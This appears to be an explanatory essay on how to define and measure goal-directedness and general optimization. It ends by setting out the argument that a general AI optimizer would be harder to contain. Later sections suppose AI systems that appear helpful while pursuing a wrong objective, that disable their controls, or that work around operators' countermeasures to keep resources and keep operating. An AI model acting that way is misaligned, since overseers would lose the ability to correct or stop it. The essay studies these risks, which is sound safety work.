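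The distinction between agents and devices weakens if a device can be any computer program. The program could contain a planner that works out the best route to a balloon, and the planner only has to be written once. The agent description can then be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting a program's running time, which penalizes describing an agent as a device with a built-in planner.

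### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper argues that observing what a system does is not enough to identify an agent, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as an engineered plug would, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

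Their main example is a mouse on ice. It can step left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three quarters of the time. Stepping left then gives the 0.70 chance, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should start stepping left. If it does, that is evidence that it was stepping right for the sake of the result.

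Two further experiments help identify the goal. In one, the experimenter arranges for the mouse's steps to have no effect on where it ends up. If its habits still change whenever the cheese moves, something other than the effect of its steps is causing the change. In the other, the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it stands. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option. Real mice do not always do this.

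The definition differs from the one in *Agents and Devices* on some important cases. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, included a network that could play well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues count this network as strongly agent-like, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its huge list of numerical settings. But if somebody changed the rules so that the usual winner lost, the trained network would keep playing the same moves, so Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent on its own. They say only that such trained systems generally do not adapt, and a network that can read might well adjust to a new rule explained to it.

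Go also shows that a system can fail the second test and still be hard to stop. An opponent who blocks one of the network's attacks will probably face another, because the block is visible on the board and the network has learned fixed responses to most of what an opponent can do.

### Scoring a suspected goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They start from a suspected goal, expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then ask how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues this goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

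MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here, s is what the system can respond to, d is what it does, and n is the number of options it has. Each model m predicts how something with that goal would behave at a given level of success in achieving it. The model is as random as possible while reaching that level, so that it adds no other assumptions about the system. The value m(d | s) is the probability a model assigns to the action the system took. Σ sums the results over all decisions, E averages over the system's real behaviour, and the score uses whichever model predicts best.

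Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and its average logarithm is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes towards it only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because a mouse that usually avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that approaches it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues say one could put a minus sign on such scores, but they use the simpler version.

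The score is zero if no action makes any difference to the suspected goal, and it falls when the goal is easy to reach. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues tested the best possible route to a goal area of one to four squares along two of the sides. The larger the area, the lower the score, because reaching it was weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the system's behaviour, the score stayed high. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so the system appeared to be pursuing only those.

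The measure has several limits, most of which MacDermott and colleagues set out themselves:

- It requires a chance to try out different behaviour in the same surroundings, so records of what a system has done are not enough.
- The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and the published experiments are small.
- Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the suspected goal is simply to do what it does. For this reason, they say, it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.
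- Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

They conclude that the score measures evidence for a goal, and that a low score may only mean somebody looked at the wrong outcomes.

### The bridge, the lake and the general optimizer

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows that a score can be badly misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that the air can push the twisting deck either clockwise or anticlockwise at each moment. In a strong wind, the suspected goal "make the swings larger" predicts every push and gets the maximum score. In a light wind, the air pushes against the motion, and the same goal gets the maximum score again because the pushes reduce the swings just as reliably. The score correctly detects a regular connection between the deck's motion and the force on it, but it cannot distinguish amplifying from steering.

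The other tests work better for the bridge. A short equation describes the deck's motion, so adding a goal to the description gains little. And if pushing along with the motion somehow made the swings smaller, the air would still push in the same direction.

The molecules of a chemical spreading through a lake drift at random, so no suspected goal predicts their next movement better than chance, and the score is zero. DDT tends to move from water into fat, so the goal "get into fat" scores above zero. But DDT fails the second test, because it would move into fat just as readily if fat started to destroy it. A mosquito population passes, because a gene variant that protects mosquitoes from DDT would become rarer over the generations if it began to make them more vulnerable.

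A general optimizer should pass all three tests if it behaves like the burglar who tries the window after finding the door locked. In the second test, adapting is good evidence of a goal, but failing to adapt is only weak evidence against one, because the test works only if the system can find out about the change. A burglar who doesn't know about a new alarm will break in exactly as before, and for the moment will look no more adaptable than the rock in the pipe.

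### The missile with reversed fins

Suppose a mechanic connects a missile's fins the wrong way round, so that a command to turn left makes it turn right. The seeker still measures the line of sight correctly and the computer still applies the same rule, but each correction now makes the error worse. In the earlier example, with a guidance constant of 3, the line of sight would be turning about three times as fast after two seconds, instead of a fifth more slowly. The missile would steer away from the aircraft until the seeker could no longer detect it.

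MacDermott and colleagues' simpler measure gives a missile whose fins work in reverse the same high score as a working one, since it avoids the aircraft as reliably as the working one pursues it. Neither missile is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The working missile follows a rule that suits its fins, and nothing in the missile would replace that rule if the fins changed. But engineers chose the rule to suit the fins, and they would have changed a sign in the software if they had known that the fins would work in reverse.

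Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which somebody has altered a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat connected to it does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained AI systems, and count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the system it produces. They call it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

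This account convincingly explains where a missile's apparent purpose comes from, but it is less helpful for comparing hazards. If the creation process counts, the bridge also passes the test, because engineers with weaker steel would have specified thicker girders. (Its goal would be to carry traffic, not to collapse.) If the creation process does not count, both the bridge and the missile fail. The test therefore puts them in the same class, even though they clearly differ. The missile's fixed rule already covers a wide range of movements by the aircraft, while nothing in a bridge corrects for attempts to prevent its collapse.

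The adaptation therefore belongs to the design process, and whether to count that process as part of the system depends on how much time there is. A pilot with ten seconds to escape can ignore the missile's designers, because they cannot change its software in flight, but an air force choosing its flares for the next decade has to take them into account. A missile would be harder to classify if it moved its fins slightly after launch, measured which way it turned, and reversed its commands if necessary. It would adapt to reversed fins by itself, though it would still follow a flare.

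### The case against an objective measure

Several researchers doubt that a test of this kind can measure something in the system itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices by the observer: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in tracing the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out these goals, like ruling out rankings invented after the event, requires something other than the behaviour.

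Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, their procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if the result depends on the choice of model, agency becomes a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes looking at how a system processes information instead, and holds that only the highest of three classes of processing allows for agency.

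Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples target MacDermott and colleagues' score. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese has no best route, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, or if a stone replaces the mouse. They argue that all behaviour in such cases is equally goal-directed. But the score is then zero, the same as for random behaviour, and it is reasonable to read this as a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such problems could easily be fixed.

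Their argument about detail is much better. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. It may be after the protein, or trying to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. Each of these goals would produce the same run across the grid. An experimenter can distinguish between two of them by changing the cheese, but there are always finer distinctions, and the mouse's behaviour so far doesn't determine which description is right.

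They also point out that the usual models include only one agent, in surroundings that do not respond to it. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Any system and the operators trying to stop it would be in much the same position as the mice.

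Looking for goals inside the system might avoid these difficulties. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained copies of a language model with feedback that depended on either a few words of each text or all of them. They consider the sparser feedback more likely to produce goal-directedness. A classifier given the models' internal activity could partly distinguish which feedback they had received, even when the models had trained on different texts. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the same goal can take many physical forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' numerical settings identified the task no better than chance. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because one used activity and the other used settings. It is also unclear whether Xu and Rivera's classifier detects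 goal-directedness or only a kind of training.

Goals may not be entirely inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow. It reliably finds cheese, but a complete map of its brain might contain nothing about cheese. A real example is a heat-seeking missile, which contains nothing that represents an aircraft.

### Stating the goal first

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model somebody uses to study it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that attributing a goal involves interpretation, but treats the score as an answer to this concern because it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Similarly, a train passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from the next seat, but it is not a matter of opinion once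 that choice is made.

Such a relative measure can support predictions. Suppose engineers write down two possible goals for a missile, "reach the aircraft" and "reach the hottest thing", and then record ten flights. At one point in each flight, the missile can turn left or right. In the first five flights it always turns towards the aircraft, so both goals predict every turn and score 0.69. In the other five, the aircraft's pilot drops a flare on the opposite side, and the missile follows the flare. Over all ten flights, "reach the hottest thing" still predicts every turn and scores 0.69. "Reach the aircraft" predicts only half the turns, no better than tossing a coin, so its score falls to zero. The engineers can then use "reach the hottest thing" to predict which way the missile will turn in an eleventh flight.

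The first five flights alone could not have distinguished the two goals, and the same difficulty is serious with capable AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objective may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves that objective. Good behaviour is then weak evidence about the goal, and it becomes weaker as systems become more capable. The situations that would distinguish the two goals may also be impossible to create safely, such as giving the system a real opportunity to disable its controls.

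Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. Heuristics are enough to distinguish optimizers from accidents. An investigator can name the harmful outcome, block the usual route to it, and observe whether the system's behaviour changes so that the outcome happens by another route. People who disagree about whether missiles have goals should still expect the same result. The investigator usually doesn't have to settle the exact details of the goal either. For example, a pilot has to escape a missile whether it is after this aircraft in particular or any aircraft.

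Choosing which outcomes to check is harder. The flights above worked as a test because somebody had already thought of heat as a possible goal. If the engineers had considered only aircraft, they would have scored the missile zero over the ten flights and might have concluded that it was not steering towards anything.

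## What makes an optimizer general

Engineers who know that a missile follows heat can predict most of what it will do, because it has so few ways of pursuing a target. A burglar's goal is usually obvious too, but how the burglar will get in is much harder to predict. The burglar is more general than the missile. People use "general" for at least four abilities that do not always occur together.

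An optimizer can be general in different ways. It may work in many domains, like a person who can play chess, cook and fill in a tax return. It may overcome many kinds of disturbance, like a tree, which can recover from losing its trunk but can do nothing except grow. It may find means that nobody listed in advance, as mosquito populations did when they became resistant to DDT. Or it may accept a new target, as Alex Flint's square-root program does, though that program is otherwise very narrow.

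A general optimizer has to work in many domains and find means that nobody listed for it. These two abilities support each other. For example, a burglar who understands locks, dogs and people has more ways into a house than one who understands only locks. The ability to overcome many disturbances largely follows from these two abilities. A changeable target is a separate property that doesn't make a system harder to stop but does make it useful to many customers, which gives companies a reason to build it.

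### A ball, a valley and a robot

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint shows how a system can become more general while its target stays the same. A barrier across the slope will stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, and so will reshaping the ball into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A sufficiently intelligent robot will move the ball over the barrier. He imagines a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a very capable robot, each able to overcome more obstacles than the last.

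Two robots at the same point in this series might work very differently. One might have a list of rules, such as "if the ball stops at a wall, lift it over", with separate rules for pits and nets. It would fail at the first obstacle its designers had not thought of. The other might have a model of the valley and work out for itself what would move the ball. Nobody could tell the robots apart by watching them deal with walls, pits and nets, but they would behave differently if somebody glued the ball to the ground. So a long record of overcoming obstacles doesn't show that a system can find methods it wasn't given. To test for that ability, testers have to invent an obstacle that the system's designers did not expect.

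The robot also adds weaknesses. Hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling, but changing one bit of memory might disable the robot. Reversing the sign in a critical calculation could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. Anyone who wants to stop the robot and can reach its wiring could exploit these weaknesses. If the robot's model covers only the ball and the valley, the robot will do nothing to prevent this.

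### Hives, dams and efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares bees, beavers and people in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither worked out its design from scratch, and neither could work out the other's. People can design both, far too quickly for natural selection to have supplied the designs. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

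Yudkowsky's short definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", the title of his post of 28 October 2008. He suggests dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses, and also by the amount of optimization that went into the system beforehand. A beaver scores poorly on the second measure because, although a dam is a very unlikely arrangement of branches, most of the optimization behind it came from natural selection. Natural selection also shaped an engineer's brain, but the engineer can use that brain on thousands of different problems.

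The division is hard to do because a million years of evolution, an hour of a programmer's time and a kilowatt-hour of electricity have no common unit. Efficiency still matters for harm because it affects speed. Insects took years to become resistant to each new insecticide, so chemists had time to look for another. A system that overcame a countermeasure in an afternoon would leave much less time to respond.

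### An average over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make generality exact. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent perceives and how much reward it gets after each action. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

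The goal is part of the environment, so one environment can reward winning at chess and another can reward losing. The measure therefore covers different goals as well as many domains. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Suppose there are only two environments. In one, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. Each coin lands heads four times out of five. In the other, the agent plays chess. Say the coin game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 15, though real descriptions would be longer. A simple learning program soon learns that "two" is the best guess, but it loses every game of chess. A chess machine wins every game but cannot make a guess about coins.

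| Agent | Reward in coin game (weight 1/32) | Reward in chess (weight 1/32,768) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Chess machine | 0 | 1 | 0.00003 |

The learner scores about 800 times as high as the chess machine. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

Luck counts for little on Legg and Hutter's measure. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. That player would score higher on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which looks only at the result. On Legg and Hutter's measure the sensible player scores higher, because most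 environments that begin this way don't punish players for continuing to say yes.

### Who chooses the weights?

Legg and Hutter have to weight the environments unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. They justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer the simpler rule.

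*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument certainly has a gap. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to guess which environment one is in, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments deserves the most credit.

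The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. Even a small number can reverse the ranking of two particular machines, though. Suppose another language has chess built in, so that chess takes 5 bits and the coin game 15. Neither description has changed by more than 10 bits, but the chess machine now scores 0.031 and the learner 0.00002. No language could favour every specialized skill in this way, because the weights can never add up to more than one.

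Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the value of K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. A more basic problem for comparing hazards is that the measure gives most of its weight to tiny games, while harm happens in the actual world, which is a single, very complicated environment. A machine's score on predicting coin tosses, for example, is weak evidence of what it could do to a power grid.

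### Trying things out in the world or in a model

Natural selection can find means that weren't listed in advance, but only by testing variants on real organisms. A planner tests actions in a model of the world and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Someone who wants to cross a river might think of swimming, imagine the current, and look for a bridge instead.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, draws a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process evaluates many options, and only the final choice matters. For example, a program might try a million combinations of settings and output the best. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten courses and keep the best one, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make later. *Control vs Selection* describes an imaginary device that would do the missile's job by selection,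 teleporting its user to any point and back until the user finds the target.

Of Demski's two kinds of optimization, selection is easier to measure because there is an actual list of options to compare with the result. A missile takes only one path, so any comparison depends on assumptions about the paths it might have taken. Yudkowsky's measure has the same baseline problem. Demski thinks people often overlook this problem because they treat the two kinds of optimization as one.

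Powerful controllers often contain selection. A chess program plays each game once and cannot take a move back, but it examines many possibilities before it moves. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead involves 30^4, or 810,000, sequences. The search can be only as good as its model. Chess programs have a perfect model of the rules, but a burglar working from an old photograph of a house may plan to enter through a window that now has bars.

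Demski is not sure that the line between selection and control is sharp. He counts natural selection as selection because it tries many variants, but it also resembles control because each variant has to survive in the real world. He suggests that the two terms may describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Others doubt that natural selection is optimization at all. *Why Ensuring Flourishing Is Not About Alignment* accepts that "survival of the fittest" describes natural selection fairly accurately, but argues that the phrase's connotations of optimization are flawed. Yudkowsky himself says that describing evolution as an optimizer is an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences. The approximation is good enough to predict that a heavily used insecticide will stop working, but not which mutation will be responsible.

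A harm is easier to prevent when people can see the failed attempts that come before it. When insecticide kills most of a mosquito population, an entomologist can count the survivors and see resistance coming. A planner tries out its plans inside its own model, so people may not see any failed attempts before one succeeds.

### Does an optimizer have to search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a much stricter definition than Flint's. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program qualifies, but a bottle cap does not, nor does a plant, which carries out responses that natural selection has already chosen. A missile that calculates its turns from a formula would not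 qualify either.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when training might produce an optimizer that nobody intended. Training a neural network is itself a search, because it adjusts the network's numerical settings until the network does well. The result may be a collection of simple rules, or it may be a system that does its own searching, which they call a mesa-optimizer. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. They expect more varied tasks to favour search, and they explain why with a toy model.

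Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimization, and that the system will face N situations, each needing a completely different response. It costs f(x) bits of training to give the system the ability to do x bits of searching for itself. The rest of the training goes into habits, and has to be divided among the N situations. Each situation then gets this many bits:

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of searching ability takes 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, putting all the training into habits gives each situation 100 bits, while putting it all into search gives each only 50. With 100 situations, habits give each 10 bits and search still gives 50, because the system can direct all of its searching ability at whatever situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. In particular, it ignores that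 real situations have a lot in common, so a habit learned in one often helps in another.

Searching also takes time and computing power each time the system does it. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) compares working out an answer with looking up an existing one. Looking up takes work too, because somebody must store the answers, and the user must find the right one and adapt it to a new case. If that work becomes easier, even a system that is good at searching may mostly rely on recall.

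Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objects that humans do not fit the definition, though they are supposed to be the standard example. People walk around, look for food and talk to each other mostly without comparing options, and he doubts that anyone will find a clear objective stored in the brain. He also describes a network trained to collect keys in a maze, which could follow the wall until it saw a key and then move towards it. An observer would say that it wanted keys, and it might keep collecting them after they stopped being useful, but it would contain no search.

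In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that people are mesa-optimizers "of a form", though not a central example. People sometimes compare strategies, and the strategies they choose shape their later habits, but they don't search through every possible plan before each movement. He also guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, relied mostly on habits. If he was right, a system can be very good at winning without meeting his definition.

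A reader of Barnett's post replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and planning. Psychologically, Bob is much more like Carol than Alice. But suppose the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time. It has a 99.999 per cent chance of holding Carol, while Bob will try to make all five layers fail at once.

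The story is a good answer to Barnett's point about people, because an hour of search a day is enough to make Bob a different kind of risk. It isn't a good answer to his point about the network, because the network can steer towards the wrong thing without any search. So it seems better to treat search as one particularly fast way of finding unlisted means than as part of the definition of an optimizer.

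### Chess engines, bacteria, markets and corporations

The four abilities come apart in some familiar systems.

| System | Many domains | Overcomes many disturbances | Finds unlisted means | Accepts a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | Only on the board | Yes, among legal moves | Only if reprogrammed |
| Population of bacteria | No | Yes, over generations | Yes | No |
| Market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through taxes and laws |
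| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model trained only on text | Yes | No | In what it writes | It has no lasting target |
| Language model trained to complete tasks | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes, by instruction |

A chess engine fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer better than any person does, yet it is narrow. It can find moves that no grandmaster has considered, but it searches only legal chess moves, so it cannot respond if its opponent tries to unplug it.

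Bacteria do no planning, but a population of them can become resistant to a drug in several ways, for example by breaking it down or pumping it out of the cell. Suppose that one bacterium in 10 million happens to resist drug A, that one in 10 million resists drug B, and that a patient carries a billion bacteria. About 100 will survive drug A. If their descendants multiply to a billion before the doctor tries drug B, about 100 of those will survive as well. But if the doctor gives both drugs at the start, the expected number of survivors is

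10^9 × 1/10^7 × 1/10^7 = 1/100,000

Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once partly because a bacterium is unlikely to resist all of them by chance. Engineers use the same calculation for independent safety barriers, multiplying the probabilities that each one fails. This works even though natural selection has produced resistance to many drugs used alone. Selection cannot adapt bacteria to a drug before they are exposed to it, but a planner that knew about the drugs could prepare for all of them in advance.

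Markets adapt without an overall plan, although the people in them make plans. If frost ruins the coffee crop in Brazil, the price rises, growers elsewhere plant more and some drinkers switch to tea. Most of these people need to know only the price. A market's target is harder to identify. Prices tend towards a level at which buyers want as much as sellers offer, but that could happen in a rich country or a starving one. Markets are very good at getting round obstacles to trade, but they don't steer the world as a whole towards any particular outcome.

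A corporation usually has a clearer target, which its board can change. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms in a market as one optimizer inside another. The inner one plans quickly but may be misguided, as when a manager relies on a bad forecast. The outer one, bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but depends on actual results. If a regulator bans a profitable chemical, a corporation may develop a substitute, move the factory abroad or lobby against the ban. Some general optimizers therefore already account for the people trying to restrain them. Corporations are also made up of people, who need sleep and sometimes resign or talk to newspapers.

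### Language models before and after training on tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can then continue a recipe, a contract or a game of chess, so it works in many domains. But if somebody changes "the hero escaped" to "the hero drowned" halfway through a story, the model will usually continue from the new version, and nothing makes it bring the hero back. In this respect it is more like Flint's billiard balls than his builders. It can still write a convincing story about a burglar who finds the door locked and tries the window, so it has some of the knowledge needed for steering before it steers towards anything itself.

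Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks, such as writing software that passes a set of tests. If the software fails, the model can read the error message and try something else. A user can also give it a new target in a sentence, which is much easier than changing a tree's target by editing its genes. Together, the model, computer and tests get back on course toward the target after many disturbances, even though the model still chooses one word at a time.

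Training rewards behaviour but does not determine what drives it. The AI safety organization Redwood Research describes several possibilities. A powerful model might pursue reward for its own sake, have a mixture of habits suited to different contexts, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each could lead the model to score well in training. The model would be similarly capable in all three cases, but it might act very differently in a situation that training did not cover.

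### Many services and no general optimizer

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether general capability requires a general optimizer. People want AI systems to do particular tasks, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft, and no single task requires every skill. A large collection of bounded services could cover the whole range of tasks even though no single service was general, provided that the collection included the service of developing new ones. Drexler calls this alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

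Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. To design a bridge, one service might interpret the council's request, a second propose designs, a third test them in simulated wind and a fourth check the others' work. People would make the final choice. Developers could test each service separately and replace any that failed. Drexler also argues that optimizing a component for a bounded task narrows what it does, because any computation spent on something else, such as thinking about world domination, is waste.

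Flint accommodates this idea by treating optimizing systems as a class larger than agents but smaller than AI services. A network that identifies faces in photographs is an AI service but not an optimizing system, because it doesn't move anything towards a target. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many systems on restricted tasks might have another advantage. If varied tasks encourage a network to develop its own search, restricted tasks might make this less likely.

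Drexler accepts that some combinations of services could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services would make general agents easier to build. He also thinks somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. But he claims that these agents would offer little practical value that the services did not already provide.

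The corporation is an awkward case for Drexler. Its accountants, lawyers and chemists each do a bounded job, and none of them could run the firm alone, but together they can find a way round a regulation. His reply to this kind of worry is that a system made of agents need not act like a single agent. That is true of a market and many badly run firms. Whether it is true of a collection of AI services depends on how people connect them. If one service keeps proposing plans, another tests them and a third carries out whatever passes, the collection may pursue a goal as persistently as a single planner.

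Another argument against Drexler is that customers will pay more for a finished job than for help with its parts. If a job has 40 steps and a person needs five minutes to check each one before starting the next, the checking takes more than three hours, even if the AI's own work is instantaneous. A company that lets the system choose its own next step saves most of that time, which will put pressure on its competitors to do the same. An agent can also deal with a problem that appears halfway through, whereas somebody has to rearrange a chain of fixed services. Safety may be worth the delay, but an accident would often hurt others more than the company that saved the time.

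The AI agents of 2026 support the economic argument more than they support Drexler's prediction about value. Companies sell systems that can take a broad instruction, choose their own steps and work for hours on a piece of software. One general model often does jobs that Drexler might have divided among dozens of specialists. But parts of his picture have held up well. Developers usually train a model in one place and customers use it in another, as he expected, and most jobs have a definite end. Many products also divide the work among several agents and use some to check the others.

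These agents are therefore often general in ability but used for bounded tasks. The bounds depend on choices a customer can change in an afternoon, such as how long an agent runs, which accounts it can use and whether anyone has to approve its next step.

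## Why a general optimizer might be harder to contain: the argument and its objections

Suppose a customer sets those bounds too loosely, and the agent turns out to be working towards an outcome nobody wanted. Operators might be able to stop it as easily as inspectors close a cracked bridge, or the agent might try to get around them as it would any other obstacle. The argument for taking the second possibility seriously is short, but people dispute almost every step of it.

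### Passive harm and active opposition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares losing control of a capable AI system with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. These accidents can be terrible, but he calls their damage passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it isn't trying to spread and cannot outwit the people cleaning it up. An AI system that sought power to reach its objectives would be working against the people trying to contain it.

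Passive harm is damage that does not adapt to efforts to stop it. Active opposition is behaviour that works around those efforts because they keep a system from reaching its target. A botched repair can make passive harm worse, but nothing directs the harm towards that result.

In a footnote to the report, Carlsmith names some closer analogies: pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves. These are all optimized for copying themselves, but Carlsmith thinks they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. The examples show that threats can resist containment to different degrees. A simple computer virus spreads the same way until somebody blocks it, and then its author may write a new version. A population of bacteria changes without an author, but only after a drug has killed most of it. An optimizer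 that can plan could change course before anyone had acted against it.

Carlsmith concentrates on power because he thinks other malfunctions are easier to limit. A faulty system that doesn't seek power can misuse only the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. People should therefore have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem before it threatens everyone. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money and computers.

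### The argument in five premises

The claim that a general optimizer would be harder to contain rests on five premises:

1. Some AI systems will be general optimizers.
2. Some of them will have targets that conflict with what people want.
3. For many targets, resources and continued operation are instrumental subgoals, which means that they are useful for reaching many different targets.
4. Such systems will therefore work around countermeasures that threaten their resources or their operation.
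5. Safety margins, backup barriers and learning from failure will therefore protect people less well against these systems than against passive hazards.

Carlsmith's own argument goes much further, with six premises that end in AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying such probabilities soon produces a small number. Six premises at 60 per cent each, for example, would give a little under 5 per cent. His overall estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent by May 2022. A system could be much harder to contain than a chemical spill without coming anywhere near disempowering humanity, so some objections to his argument do not affect the shorter one.

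### Optimizing hard inside a game

A chess engine, which considers nothing but chess moves, is an obvious counterexample to the idea that powerful optimization is dangerous in itself.

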